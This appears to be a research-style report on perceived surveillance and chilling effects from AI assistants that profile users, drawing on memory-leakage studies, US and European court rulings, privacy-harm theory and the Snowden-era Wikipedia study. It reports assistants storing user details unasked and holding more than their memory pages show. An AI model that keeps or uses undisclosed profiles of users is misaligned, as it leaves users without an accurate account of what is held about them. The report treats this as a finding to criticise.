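# Perceived Surveillance as a Harm in AI Assistants That Profile Their Users

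## What perceived surveillance is and how an AI assistant profiles its users

Perceived surveillance is a person's belief or feeling that someone is watching or recording them, whether or not anyone is. Communication researchers have studied it mostly in online advertising, and legal scholars mostly in relation to the state. It also arises with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these assistants about their health and relationships, and many assistants now keep notes on their users. A person who believes that an assistant is building a record of them may decide not to ask a lawful question, even if nobody would have misused the answer.

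Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on mental health, sexual health and relationships. One man who responded would not discuss his gender or sexual orientation with a chatbot. Suppose a man in his position has a question about sexual health, opens a chatbot, wonders where his words will end up and closes the window. He typed nothing, so no company has sold his data and no stranger has read it, but he has still gone without an answer. How much this harms him depends on where else he can ask. Some LGBTQ+ respondents in the survey turned to chatbots because they lacked supportive friends or the money for a professional, and some expected less bias from a chatbot than from the people they knew.

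The survey cannot show how often this happens. LGBTQ+ respondents were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than other respondents to have used a chatbot in a given situation, but the comparison group had only 13 people. Respondents also gave reasons for not using chatbots that had nothing to do with being watched, such as chatbots' tendency to flatter users.

### The belief and what it does

Zhang (2026), in *Feeling watched*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, distinguishes the feeling of surveillance from a "surveillance episode", an instance of data collection that a person can directly observe. Examples include seeing an advertisement that plainly draws on one's browsing and viewing the list of interests that a company has inferred. The feeling can arise from an episode or from an assumption. Lefkeli, Tulan and Gürhan-Canli (2022), in *Being observed in the digital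 era*, likewise argue that consumers may think companies, governments or other people are observing them, regardless of what they know.

Much of what people have in mind when they feel watched online is dataveillance. *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) defines it as the automated, continuous and unspecific collection, retention and analysis of digital traces. "Unspecific" means that the collector needs no suspicion or immediate purpose, since storage is cheap and the data might prove useful.

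A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful speech, reading or other activity for fear of consequences. The term comes from American law. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required people to ask the post office for any mail it classed as communist propaganda. The rule did not ban the mail, but few people would want their name on such a request. Büchi and colleagues give a more recent example. In the summer of 2020 the US president suspended renewals of temporary work visas, and a graduate student wrote on Twitter that they had wanted to comment on the news but had kept quiet because they feared for their own renewal. Nobody would have known about the student's silence if the student had not mentioned it.

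Büchi and colleagues propose that when something makes a person more aware of data collection, the person thinks a bad outcome is more likely, then views posting or searching less favorably, and then intends to do less of it. The researchers expect most everyday cases to involve vaguer fears than losing a visa. Some people protect their data better and carry on instead of holding back.

This chain includes only the belief that one is being watched; actual watching matters as one possible cause of that belief. The classic illustration is the panopticon, a prison designed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. A lone overseer can see into every cell, and as *Occluded Oculus* (2026) describes it, the inmates cannot tell when the overseer is looking. They therefore always behave as if they are being watched, and would do so even if the tower were empty for an afternoon.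 *Occluded Oculus* extends the comparison to AI surveillance and holds that people regulate themselves because they feel constantly watched, rather than because they fear a direct sanction. That is a stronger claim than the mechanism above, in which people hold back because they expect something bad to follow.

### Four ways an assistant holds information about a user

In this report, a profile is whatever an AI system has inferred or stored about a particular user. An assistant can get this information in four ways, which differ widely in how much the user can see.

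An assistant may make guesses about its user within a single conversation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such guesses inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older open model. They generated thousands of artificial conversations with users of known age, gender, education and social class, and trained probes (simple classifiers) to read those attributes from the model's internal state. The best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the model's answer included direct and connecting flights. After they altered its internal state to set the user's social class to low, its answer stated that there were no direct flights.

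Later work has weakened the first of these results. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) found that predictions from users' wording alone did almost as well as the probes. High probe accuracy therefore does not establish that the model had formed a picture of the user, since the probe may only be picking up what the text already reveals. The Hawaii result survives this objection, because Garg's method does not test what a model does with information. That result shows that a setting for social class can steer the answers, though not how often this happens without intervention. Guesses also get worse outside artificial conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested how well a model could guess users' attributes from conversations. The model scored 58.6 out of 100 on gender, where random guessing scored 33.3, and 33.0 on education, which is no better than chance. Ordinary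 chat interfaces show users none of this, so Chen and colleagues had to build a dashboard to display it.

Saved memories are easier to inspect. Memory carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones, and its simplest form is a set of short written notes. The user can ask for a note, but *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) documents that ChatGPT may also save details without being asked. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude writes its notes during the chat and lists them by topic in the settings, where the user can read, edit or delete them. By default, it leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics.

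An assistant can also write a profile in the background by condensing many conversations into a running summary. ChatGPT's newer memory works this way. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the summary users see is a high-level view that may omit details the assistant can still use. Users therefore cannot tell how much of the profile they are seeing.

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tried to measure how much assistants remember about users without showing them. In June and July 2026 they chatted with five assistants as two invented people, each with dozens of personal attributes. The attributes had unusual values, so an assistant was unlikely to guess them correctly. They then compared what each assistant's memory page displayed with what the assistant revealed when asked specific questions. When the chats had contained no request to remember anything, the questions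 revealed on average 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory pages did. The gap varied widely between products. It was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude, while Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the attributes they had kept.

Even after the researchers had deleted everything, specific questions still produced a leakage rate of 26.7 per cent for ChatGPT, compared with 0.6 per cent for Claude and zero for Gemini. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to spread through its systems, which may explain part of ChatGPT's rate.

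All of this depends on the logs that the company keeps. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that the company keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, then normally erases them within 30 days unless it needs them for security or legal reasons or has already separated them from the account. It may also keep a copy of a "temporary" chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a similar 30-day limit for deleted chats, but if an automated system flags a chat as breaking the rules, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the system's scores for up to seven. Users can read their own chat history, but they do not normally see these scores or the copies kept after deletion.

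Switching off memory leaves the logs in place. It also leaves the model free to guess from whatever the user types next.

### Being watched and believing it

Since the belief and the fact can come apart, there are four possible situations.

| | Believes that someone is watching or recording | Does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Watched or recorded | Volunteers who know that researchers are monitoring their social media use | ChatGPT users in 2025 whose deleted chats OpenAI was preserving under a court order |
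| Not watched or recorded | Someone who thinks their phone overheard a conversation, when a related advertisement reached them for another reason | Someone using a model that runs entirely on their own computer |

In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, Saha (2025) describes a study from his own research in which some volunteers posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and chose more "appropriate" language once they knew they were being monitored. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports on ChatGPT users who were surprised to learn that chats they had deleted still existed, and so had no chance to adjust what they wrote.

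Real cases are often hard to place in the table. Zhang describes leaving a cinema with a partner who mentioned a streaming service for arthouse films, then seeing an Instagram advertisement for it a few hours later. The couple suspected that a device had been listening. The story doesn't establish whether one had, and Instagram could have collected other data.

A user can also be right about one kind of surveillance and wrong about another. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions of companion chatbots, drawn from a collection of 2,909 posts. Users seldom distinguished between model training, moderation and profiling. These merged with confusing icons and policy language into a general sense of being watched. Such a user may correctly believe that the company stores their chats but wrongly believe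 that an employee reads them.

### Observation, misuse and what the harm could be

Observation happens when a person or a system records what someone does. Misuse is a separate event, in which somebody uses the record against that person, for instance by leaking it or by refusing a visa because of it. One Reddit user in the study by Azam and colleagues permanently deleted their account after finding that a companion chatbot had saved notes about their social anxiety and a traumatic experience. The feature had worked as designed, and nobody had used the notes against them. Fear of misuse is distinct from both observation and misuse, and it can be strong even where no misuse ever occurs, as it was for the student with the visa.

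If observation, or the mere belief in it, does harm without misuse, there are at least three accounts of what the harm consists in.

One account holds that the harm is the distress of feeling watched, even if nothing else follows from it. This is close to what the legal scholar Ryan Calo calls subjective privacy harm. Segijn's *The validation of the Perceived Surveillance Scale* tests a measure of this feeling in two surveys and an experiment. Scores on the scale correlate positively with privacy concern and with finding things creepy, but the correlations don't show which causes which. Better evidence would come from changing what people believe about being recorded while keeping the actual recording the same, then asking how they feel and for how long. Low distress would be hard to interpret. Zhang discusses people who conclude that protecting their privacy is futile, and this resignation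 may be a way of coping with the feeling rather than a sign that it is absent. The account also implies that a false reassurance would remove the harm if people believed it.

Another account defines the harm as the lawful things people avoid doing, such as asking the question that the man never typed. The evidence has to come from behaviour, because a person may feel calm and still avoid a subject. Feelings matter only as a cause. An unasked question leaves no trace, so researchers must compare groups of people, or the same people at different times. Festic, Büchi and colleagues did this in a field experiment lasting several weeks, reported in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*. It also matters whether the silence lasts and whether people find the answer elsewhere, in which case they lose little more than convenience. Büchi and colleagues hypothesise that people communicate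 less freely after a data scandal and then recover mostly but not fully, so that repeated scandals slowly lower the ordinary level of free communication. Testing this would require data collected over a long period.

On the remaining account, the harm is a loss of freedom through dependence on someone else's goodwill. The idea is old in republican political thought, where the standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave is unfree because the master could. Applied to an assistant, the complaint would be that a company holds an intimate record of the user and could change how it uses that record, while the user could do little to prevent it. Some of the Reddit users reasoned this way. One dismissed a platform's assurance that users keep "full ownership" of what they write, arguing that users gave up every right that ownership normally brings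 under the same terms.

This last account concerns power, so the relevant facts are who can change the retention rules, whether users can refuse a change or enforce a promise, and whether deletion actually removes the data. Surveys of feelings and counts of searches have little bearing on it. The account also sorts the cases in the table differently. Distress and unasked questions occur where people believe that someone is watching, even if they are wrong, whereas dependence exists wherever a company holds the record. Dependence would therefore include the ChatGPT users who thought their chats were gone and exclude the person whose phone never listened.

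## Two courts on whether fear of being watched is an injury

Long before AI assistants existed, courts considered whether collecting information about people can harm them even if no one misuses it. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that people could not sue over Army files on civilians just because the files discouraged them from political activity. In 1983 West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated the same kind of discouragement as a reason to recognise a new constitutional right. However, the American court was deciding who may bring a case, while the German court was mainly deciding what the constitution protects. Both cases concerned governments, so neither ruling sets rules for a company that runs a chatbot.

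### The Army's files and the "subjective chill"

President Johnson sent federal troops to help put down riots in Detroit in the summer of 1967, and he sent troops out again after the assassination of Martin Luther King. The Army had only a general plan for such work. According to the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), Army Intelligence then began collecting information about public activities that might lead to disorder. Most of it came from newspapers and other publications, but agents also went to open meetings and noted the sponsors, the speakers and the approximate attendance. The Army stored the reports in a computer at Fort Holabird, Maryland, and sent copies to major posts around the country.

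In January 1970 *The Washington Monthly* published an account of the system. A group of civilians sued, taking many of their facts from the article. The Army had reports on most of them or on organisations they belonged to, but the civilians conceded that the Army had taken no specific action against them. They complained that the system's existence discouraged them from using their rights under the First Amendment, which protects speech and assembly.

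The trial judge asked the plaintiffs' lawyer what exactly was so discouraging. The lawyer answered that in some future disorder the Army might arrive with a list of troublemakers and put people in military prisons. The judge replied that courts could still order the release of anyone held unlawfully. The lawyer also said "we're not quite sure exactly what they have in mind", and that this uncertainty was what caused the chill. The judge dismissed the case before trial, an appeals court revived it, and the Supreme Court ended it by five votes to four.

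Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, accepted that a government can violate the Constitution by discouraging speech without banning it, as with the post office rule on communist mail. But in all the earlier cases, the government had regulated, forbidden or compelled something, and the plaintiff was subject to that power. These plaintiffs only knew of the Army's activity and feared what it might later do with the results. A subjective chill, Burger wrote, was "not an adequate substitute for a claim of specific present objective harm" or of a specific future threat.

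The plaintiffs had also weakened their own case. Their lawyer admitted that the plaintiffs were not intimidated, but argued that they represented millions of less courageous Americans. Burger answered that nobody may sue over an injury to someone else. This rule makes a chilling effect very hard to challenge in court, because people silenced by the Army's files are unlikely to sue, and a plaintiff willing to sue the Army is poor evidence that the files silence people.

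Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, disputed the majority's account of the facts. He described agents who posed as reporters and students, and he cited a senator's finding that gossip from the system had reached security-clearance files, where it put people's jobs at risk. Douglas argued that if people had to wait until they lost a job before suing, surveillance would in practice escape review by the courts. Justice William Brennan's shorter dissent said the plaintiffs were entitled to try to prove their case, but took no position on whether they could. Because there was no trial, the courts never established which description of the Army's methods was right, or whether anyone had stayed away from a meeting.

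### Costs that people impose on themselves

The *Laird* plaintiffs lacked standing. A federal court will hear only a person who has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury because of the conduct they challenge. Burger applied this rule strictly because of the separation of powers. Without the rule, he wrote, courts would become permanent monitors of the executive, which was Congress's job. He called the ruling narrow and gave no view on whether the Army should have kept the files.

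Forty years later, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to people who had acted on their fear. A 2008 law allowed the government, with a special court's approval, to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without showing that each target worked for a foreign power. Lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers sued on the day it passed. One of the lawyers, Scott McKay, had a client who had been acquitted of terrorism charges. McKay said that before 2008 the government had intercepted some 10,000 phone calls and 20,000 emails involving this client. The plaintiffs said they now avoided certain calls and emails, spoke in generalities, and would have to travel to hold some conversations in person.

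They lost, again by five to four. Justice Samuel Alito held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and he counted five things the plaintiffs could only guess at:

- whether the government would target their contacts
- whether it would use this law rather than some other power
- whether the special court would agree
- whether the interception would succeed
- whether it would pick up the plaintiffs' own words.

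Alito wrote that people cannot create standing by spending money on precautions against something they fear. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought interception very likely. He pointed out that in 2011 the government made 1,676 applications to the special court, withdrew two and won approval for the rest.

In *Clapper*, Breyer observed that nobody denied that intercepting a private conversation would be a concrete injury, and he did not say that anyone had to misuse the recording. The two sides disagreed about how likely the interception was.

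Alito also had to explain an earlier case in which the Court had let residents near a polluted river sue a company because its discharges had led them to stop using the water. They too had given up a lawful activity out of concern. Alito wrote that in their case no one disputed that the discharges were continuing, so the only question was whether the residents had reacted reasonably. American law can therefore treat giving up an activity as an injury if the hazard people are avoiding is undisputed.

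In that respect a chatbot user is closer to the river residents than to McKay. OpenAI and Anthropic publish descriptions of what they store, so the user doesn't have to guess whether a record exists. The comparison is limited because the discharges into the river were illegal and storing a chat usually isn't. Alito also wrote that neither the river case nor others like it allowed people to sue over a chilling effect from a policy that doesn't regulate or compel them.

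Neither American decision settles whether the fear, or the silence it produces, is a harm. Alito accepted that a standing rule might leave nobody able to challenge a practice, but he did not consider that a reason to relax the rule. A practice that nobody has standing to challenge can still be unlawful, and so it can also still do damage.

### A right drawn from uncertainty

West Germany planned a full census for the spring of 1983. Deutschlandmuseum's *Stop the census! Badge* describes how citizens' groups called on households to boycott it. Under the census law, people who refused to answer could be fined. The questions covered religious membership, main source of income, occupation, the journey to work and rent. The law also allowed municipalities to correct their residents' registers from the census forms, and statistics offices to pass individual records, without names, to other authorities.

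The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) starts from the idea that a free person must be able to decide what to do and then do it. People who cannot tell what others know about them are less able to decide freely. If they worry that the authorities might permanently store a record of unconventional behaviour, they "will try not to draw attention to themselves". Someone who expects the state to record attendance at an assembly might stay at home and so give up a constitutional right. The judges counted this as a loss to the person and to the common good, because a democracy depends on citizens who take part.

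From this they derived a right to informational self-determination, which in principle gives people the authority to decide on the disclosure and use of their own data.

The *Laird* plaintiffs' lawyer had made nearly the same argument when he said that not knowing what the Army had in mind caused the chill. Burger treated this vagueness as a defect in the claim, whereas the German judges thought uncertainty caused the damage. The judges' view of how people behave was plausible, but they cited no study for it, and in their example of the assembly they claimed only that the effect "might" occur. Researchers later looked for such effects in Wikipedia reading and Google searches after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures.

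The judges used fear to help explain why the right should exist, but they decided whether it had been breached by looking at what the law allowed officials to do. They thought some of the public alarm might come from misconceptions about the census, and they upheld the questions on condition that parliament added safeguards. These included written notice of people's rights, early deletion of names and addresses, and a ban on sending census officials to work close to their own homes. The judges struck down the rules on correcting the registers and on passing records to authorities for their administrative work, because people could not tell who would use their answers or for what.

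The judges also explained that a harmless-looking fact can be sensitive, depending on what other records computers can link it to. They concluded that the census answers could not produce personality profiles unless officials joined them to other files. An assistant that condenses months of conversation into a running summary routinely joins facts in this way.

The German court had its own rule that a law must affect complainants individually, presently and directly. Normally these complainants would have had to wait for an official demand for their answers, but the judges made an exception, partly because officials were to carry out the census on everyone within a very short time. The complainants also faced a legal duty to answer, the kind of compulsion that Burger had found missing in *Laird*, so an American court could probably have heard a challenge to such a census without departing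 from that decision. The two courts disagreed more about whether uncertainty about a record deserves any legal weight than about who may sue.

### Storage as an interference in itself

The next case in the European line involved no compulsion, at least for the people whose data was at stake. A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep data on who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Fabbrini (2015), in *Human Rights in the Digital Age*, gives the period as up to two years. An Irish organisation challenged the scheme, as did more than 11,000 people in Austria. The national courts asked the EU's highest court whether the directive was valid, so that court did not have to decide who could sue.

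In *Digital Rights Ireland Ltd v Minister for Communications, Marine and Natural Resources* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that storing the data was in itself an interference with the right to private life, whether or not the information was sensitive or anyone had suffered any inconvenience. Access by the authorities was a further interference.

The judges considered people's feelings when they assessed how serious the interference was. They reasoned that if companies keep people's data and authorities use it without telling them, those people are likely to feel that their private lives are under constant surveillance. The judges were cautious about chilling effects, saying only that it was "not inconceivable" that storage would change how people used telephones and email.

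An interference can still be lawful if it is proportionate, and fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. But the Court of Justice annulled this directive because it covered practically the whole population of Europe, including people with no connection to any crime, and made no exception for communications protected by professional secrecy.

On this reasoning, the directive interfered as much with a person who had never heard of it as with one who worried about it. This is close to the account of harm as dependence, and it is where the two legal traditions differ most. In *Laird*, the "mere existence" of a data-gathering system did not give the plaintiffs a case, while in Luxembourg the existence of stored data was enough to require a justification. Part of the difference comes from the kind of data involved, since the American majority believed that the Army had mostly gathered public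 information and the European data was private.

The European judges did accept that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact, because it did not let anyone learn the content of communications. A chatbot's logs, by contrast, consist of content. The ruling does not directly govern a company that keeps chats for its own purposes, but it does not support the view that storing records is harmless until someone misuses them.

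### Calo's two categories and a longer list

*The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2011) recognizes two kinds of privacy harm. Subjective harm is the perception of unwanted observation, and it consists of states such as anxiety, embarrassment and fear. Calo's examples include the concern about Army surveillance in *Laird*. Objective harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person, as in identity theft.

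Calo compares the feeling of being watched to assault, and the use of what the watcher learns to battery. In law, battery is unwanted physical contact and assault is the apprehension of it, so a raised fist can be an assault even if no blow lands. Similarly, the feeling of being watched is largely an apprehension that someone will use what they learn.

Calo also suggests judging the size of a subjective harm by how much observation people perceive and how strongly they object to it. In an American case of 1881, a woman in labour let a doctor's companion stay because she thought he was a medical man. He observed her only once, but she would have objected very strongly had she known he was not one. People object little to each street camera, but Calo thinks that extensive coverage could still amount to harm.

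The most disputed part of Calo's account is that he separates harm from violation. A violation requires somebody to do something, but a subjective harm can occur when nobody has done anything. Writing for Stanford CIS (2010), the university's centre for internet law, Calo applied this to Tyler Clementi, a student who died by suicide after his roommate had spied on him with a webcam. Whether anyone had recorded or broadcast the footage was relevant to whether there was a violation. Calo argued that the harm depended on what Clementi believed, and that being unsure who had seen the footage could have been nearly as bad as being certain. Conversely, Calo doubts that a Peeping Tom does privacy harm if nobody ever notices him, although he certainly commits a violation.

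Calo's scheme has no obvious place for a question that someone decides not to ask. If the man who closed the chatbot window was calm when he did it, he has no unwelcome feeling, and nobody has used information against him.

*Privacy Harms* (2022), by the American law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, divides privacy harms into physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. It classes distress as a psychological harm and chilling effects as an autonomy harm, alongside manipulation and lack of control over one's data. Someone who holds back for fear of being watched can therefore count as harmed without being upset. Citron and Solove also argue that many privacy lawsuits should not require proof of harm at all, because those suits are meant to deter bad practice rather than to compensate somebody. On that view, standing rules like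 the one in *Clapper* apply the wrong test in a large class of cases.

Calo had objected that an earlier taxonomy of Solove's gave no principle for excluding anything, and he feared that "privacy harm" would come to mean very little. A longer list of harms invites the same objection. The worry is fair, but it is weakest for chilling effects, which are plainly connected with observation, since people hold back because they think someone is watching or recording. The broader list is more useful for an assistant's users because it counts the questions they don't ask as well as their bad feelings.

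### Unreasonable fears

Calo's definition seems too broad. If believing that one is watched is enough, then a man who wrongly believes that his neighbours have bugged his home has suffered a privacy harm. Calo accepts this, and mentions the mistaken beliefs of a person with paranoid schizophrenia as a case of harm that nobody else caused. The objection is that people would then be held responsible for surveillance that others had only imagined.

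In *Clapper*, the appeals court had been willing to hear people whose fear of surveillance was not "fanciful, paranoid, or otherwise unreasonable". Alito, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected that standard as too lenient. Under it, a plaintiff who could not show that interception was imminent could buy a plane ticket, call it a precaution, and then need to show only that the fear was not irrational.

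The reply is that harm and responsibility are separate. The man with the toaster is suffering, and a doctor would have good reason to help him, but his neighbours did nothing to cause his fear and owe him nothing. To hold someone responsible, one must also show that their conduct made the fear reasonable, and that question was still open for the people who stopped using the river.

Whether a fear is reasonable depends on what people are able to find out. The Federal Constitutional Court observed that only experts could fully understand what data processing made possible, and that nobody had recognised early enough that people needed reliable information. It therefore did not simply blame the public for its misconceptions about the census. A customer who can see only part of their profile may sensibly suspect something that an engineer at OpenAI would be foolish to suspect.

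This reply works well for courts, which have to assign blame, but it leaves out real losses. Suppose many users wrongly believe that employees read every chat, and so do not ask about worrying symptoms. Their questions go unanswered whether or not the belief is reasonable. A company may fairly deny blame for the rumour, but it still has a reason to correct it if it can do so cheaply. The case for expensive product changes is weaker when the fear has no basis, because the changes might not remove it.

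### The truthful reporter

The *Laird* complaint drew on a magazine article about the Army's surveillance. If the harm is the perception of being watched, then for many readers it began when they read the article, and the journalist looks more like its cause than the Army does. This account of harm is presumably mistaken, because it implies that we should condemn accurate reporting about surveillance.

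Calo gives the example of a 1964 New Hampshire case in which a landlord had secretly recorded his tenants' conversations. If a neighbour had found the device and told the tenants, their distress would have started with the neighbour's words, but it would have been about what the landlord did, and the landlord had made those words true. A person can help cause someone's distress without wronging them. A neighbour who invented the story would be to blame, so accuracy matters to responsibility even though a false belief can hurt just as much as a true one.

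Knowing about surveillance can distress people, but they need to know about it to press for change. A Senate subcommittee held hearings on the Army's system, and the Army cut it back and destroyed the computer records along with what the plaintiffs called the "blacklist".

Neither answer fully defends the view that distress is the only harm. Some readers can do nothing about a record, so the article only worries them. On that view, the article has made their lives worse, and concealment would have spared them. This problem goes away if storing the record already wrongs the people in it, as the Court of Justice of the European Union held, or if lack of control is itself a harm, as Citron and Solove maintain. The journalist then reveals a harm that existed before publication, and the distress of learning about it is an additional harm.

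A company that tells its users about their profiles cannot rely fully on this defence. Unlike the magazine, which had no power over the Army's files, the company is reporting on its own records and can change what it keeps if the news alarms people.

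## Wikipedia reading and Google searches after the Snowden disclosures

The German judges of 1983 had little research on chilling effects to draw on. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer had published the classic account in 1978, but he admitted that its assumptions about human behaviour were "most likely unprovable" (quoted in Penney, 2016, *Chilling Effects*). In June 2013, a leak of classified documents gave researchers a way to test those assumptions.

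### What changed in June 2013

On 6 June 2013, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* ran the first stories based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). They described how the agency collected phone records and drew data from large internet companies through a secret programme called PRISM. By the following year, 87 per cent of American adults had heard at least a little about the surveillance, according to a survey that Penney cites.

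The NSA's surveillance was much the same in July 2013 as in May, but the public knew far more about it after the Snowden disclosures in June. This makes the disclosures a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes one thing and leaves the rest roughly as it was. If the disclosures led people to read less about car bombs, they were reacting to what they had learned rather than to a change in the surveillance.

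The surveillance was also real, so what people learned from the disclosures was largely true. Studies of June 2013 therefore show the effect of learning about surveillance, but not the effect of wrongly believing that someone is watching.

The usual way to analyse such an event is an interrupted time series. Researchers measure the same thing at regular intervals, fit one straight line to the measurements before the event and another to those after it, and compare the two. For monthly page views the equation is:

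views in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × (0 before the event, 1 after) + *d* × (months since the event) + error

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the monthly growth before the event, *c* is the immediate jump or drop, and *d* is the change in monthly growth afterwards. The method accounts for growth or decline that was already under way, but it cannot separate the event's effect from the effects of anything else that happened at about the same time.

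### Forty-eight Wikipedia articles

Penney applied this method to Wikipedia. He took his topics from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and matched the terms under "terrorism" to 48 English-language articles. The terms included "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism", but also "Pakistan", "Nigeria" and "recruitment". He used the list as a stand-in for subjects that people might avoid if they thought the government was watching, and did not assume that readers knew of it.

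To check this, he asked 415 internet users to rate each topic from 1 to 5 on four questions, such as how likely they would be to delete their browser history after reading about it. The average answer was 2.62 for how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. That is below the midpoint of 3, so most raters found these topics mildly sensitive.

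The articles received about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Two months stood out because of wars in Gaza. The article on Hamas normally had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014. Penney reported results with and without it, and the choice matters:

- With Hamas included, views dropped by more than 30 per cent in June 2013, but the trend afterwards did not change significantly.
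- Without Hamas, views dropped by just under 25 per cent. They had been growing by 41,421 a month before the disclosures, and afterwards they shrank by 26,092 a month.

Penney then narrowed the set to the 30 articles with the highest privacy ratings that had no extreme months, and compared them with articles he expected to worry nobody.

| Articles | Change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
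| 30 sensitive terrorism articles | Down about 26% | Turned from growth to decline |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related subjects | Down about 19%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as "Bridge" | Down about 2%, not statistically significant | Continued an earlier decline |
| 26 of the most popular articles | Down, not statistically significant | No significant change |
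| All of English Wikipedia | Down about 15% | Kept growing |

Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15 per cent of its views that month, so Penney attributed only the remaining 11 points of the drop in the sensitive articles to a chilling effect. That is a little under 100,000 views a month. These are page views rather than people, and nobody knows how many of the missing readers found the same facts elsewhere.

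The 11-point figure depends heavily on the comparison group. The excess drop is about 24 points against the infrastructure articles and about 7 against the security articles. Penney also fitted each group separately, and finding a significant drop in one group but not in another does not show that the two drops differ by more than chance. The drops of 26 and 19 per cent are fairly close. The evidence for a change in trend is better, since only the sensitive articles turned from growth to decline.

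### Boston, summer and mobile phones

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised Penney's study for its "methodological diligence". The study received a more critical reading after the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA and submitted it as evidence. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to respond.

In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), Salzberg examined the 48 articles individually. Their busiest month came before May 2013 for 35 articles, after the disclosures for 11, and in May for only two. Salzberg concluded that the decline could not have started with Snowden's disclosures. The count supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because a single news story can determine an article's busiest month, and readership can drop in June without having peaked in May.

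His objection to the combined figures is stronger. Total views peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May. Some of the decline attributed to fear of the NSA may therefore reflect fading interest in the bombing.

Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that his method did not require a peak in May. He compared models that placed the break in March, April, May or June, and reported that June fitted best in 46 of 48 tests. He added that the four topics raters found most sensitive (improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate) all rose until about June and then fell.

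But those are also the topics people would look up after a bombing. Because high privacy ratings and a surge of interest after Boston go together, this comparison cannot distinguish the two explanations. Penney's 48 tests do not settle the question either. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, pointed out that many of them repeated one another, since a model of total views and a model of average views differ only in their units. More importantly, each model allowed only one break. A better test would allow for interest rising and fading after the bombing, and measure any further drop in June. None of the 48 tests did this, and Salzberg offered no model of his own.

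The June timing of the disclosures also complicates the study. Wikimedia's own witness testified that use of English Wikipedia dips in summer because many people are out of school, although Penney saw no reason to expect people to read about terrorism in spring but not in summer. A seasonal dip could explain some of the drop across the whole site, but not why views of the sensitive articles fell more than views of the rest.

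Another problem is that Penney's counts for individual articles left out mobile phones, which could make a steady readership look like a shrinking one over the long term. Salzberg estimated that mobile views grew from 12 per cent of the total in January 2012 to 32 per cent by August 2014. If the total had stayed level, that shift alone would have cut desktop views by about 23 per cent. The shift was gradual, so it cannot account for a sudden drop in one month.

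Salzberg then tracked the articles' readership to November 2018. Penney objected that the later figures included mobile views and the earlier ones did not, so Salzberg added a rough estimate of mobile views to the earlier years. On the adjusted figures, readership in 2015 and 2016 was at or above its level in 2012 to 2014. The later data do not support the "possibly permanent" decline Penney described in 2016, although they are consistent with a drop that lasted some months.

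Both men were working for a side in a lawsuit, which ended without showing that either was right. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency* records that the trial court ruled for the government in December 2019 because Wikimedia had not produced enough evidence that the NSA was monitoring its communications. Data on what people read could not have supplied that evidence. The ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA* notes that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023.

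### Google searches in the United States and abroad

Penney had borrowed his design from a study of Google searches. Alex Marthews, a privacy campaigner, and Catherine Tucker, a professor at MIT, tracked 282 search terms in 11 countries for the first version, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014), and had extended the study to 41 countries by 2017. In a note published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker wrote that there were many reasons to expect no change in searches, including that the revelations might interest few people.

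Marthews and Tucker started from the same Homeland Security list. According to Priceonomics, they added relatively neutral terms and personally sensitive ones such as "escorts" and "gender reassignment". Independent raters scored every term on several scales, including how likely searching for it was to get someone into trouble with the US government and how embarrassing it would be if a friend found out.

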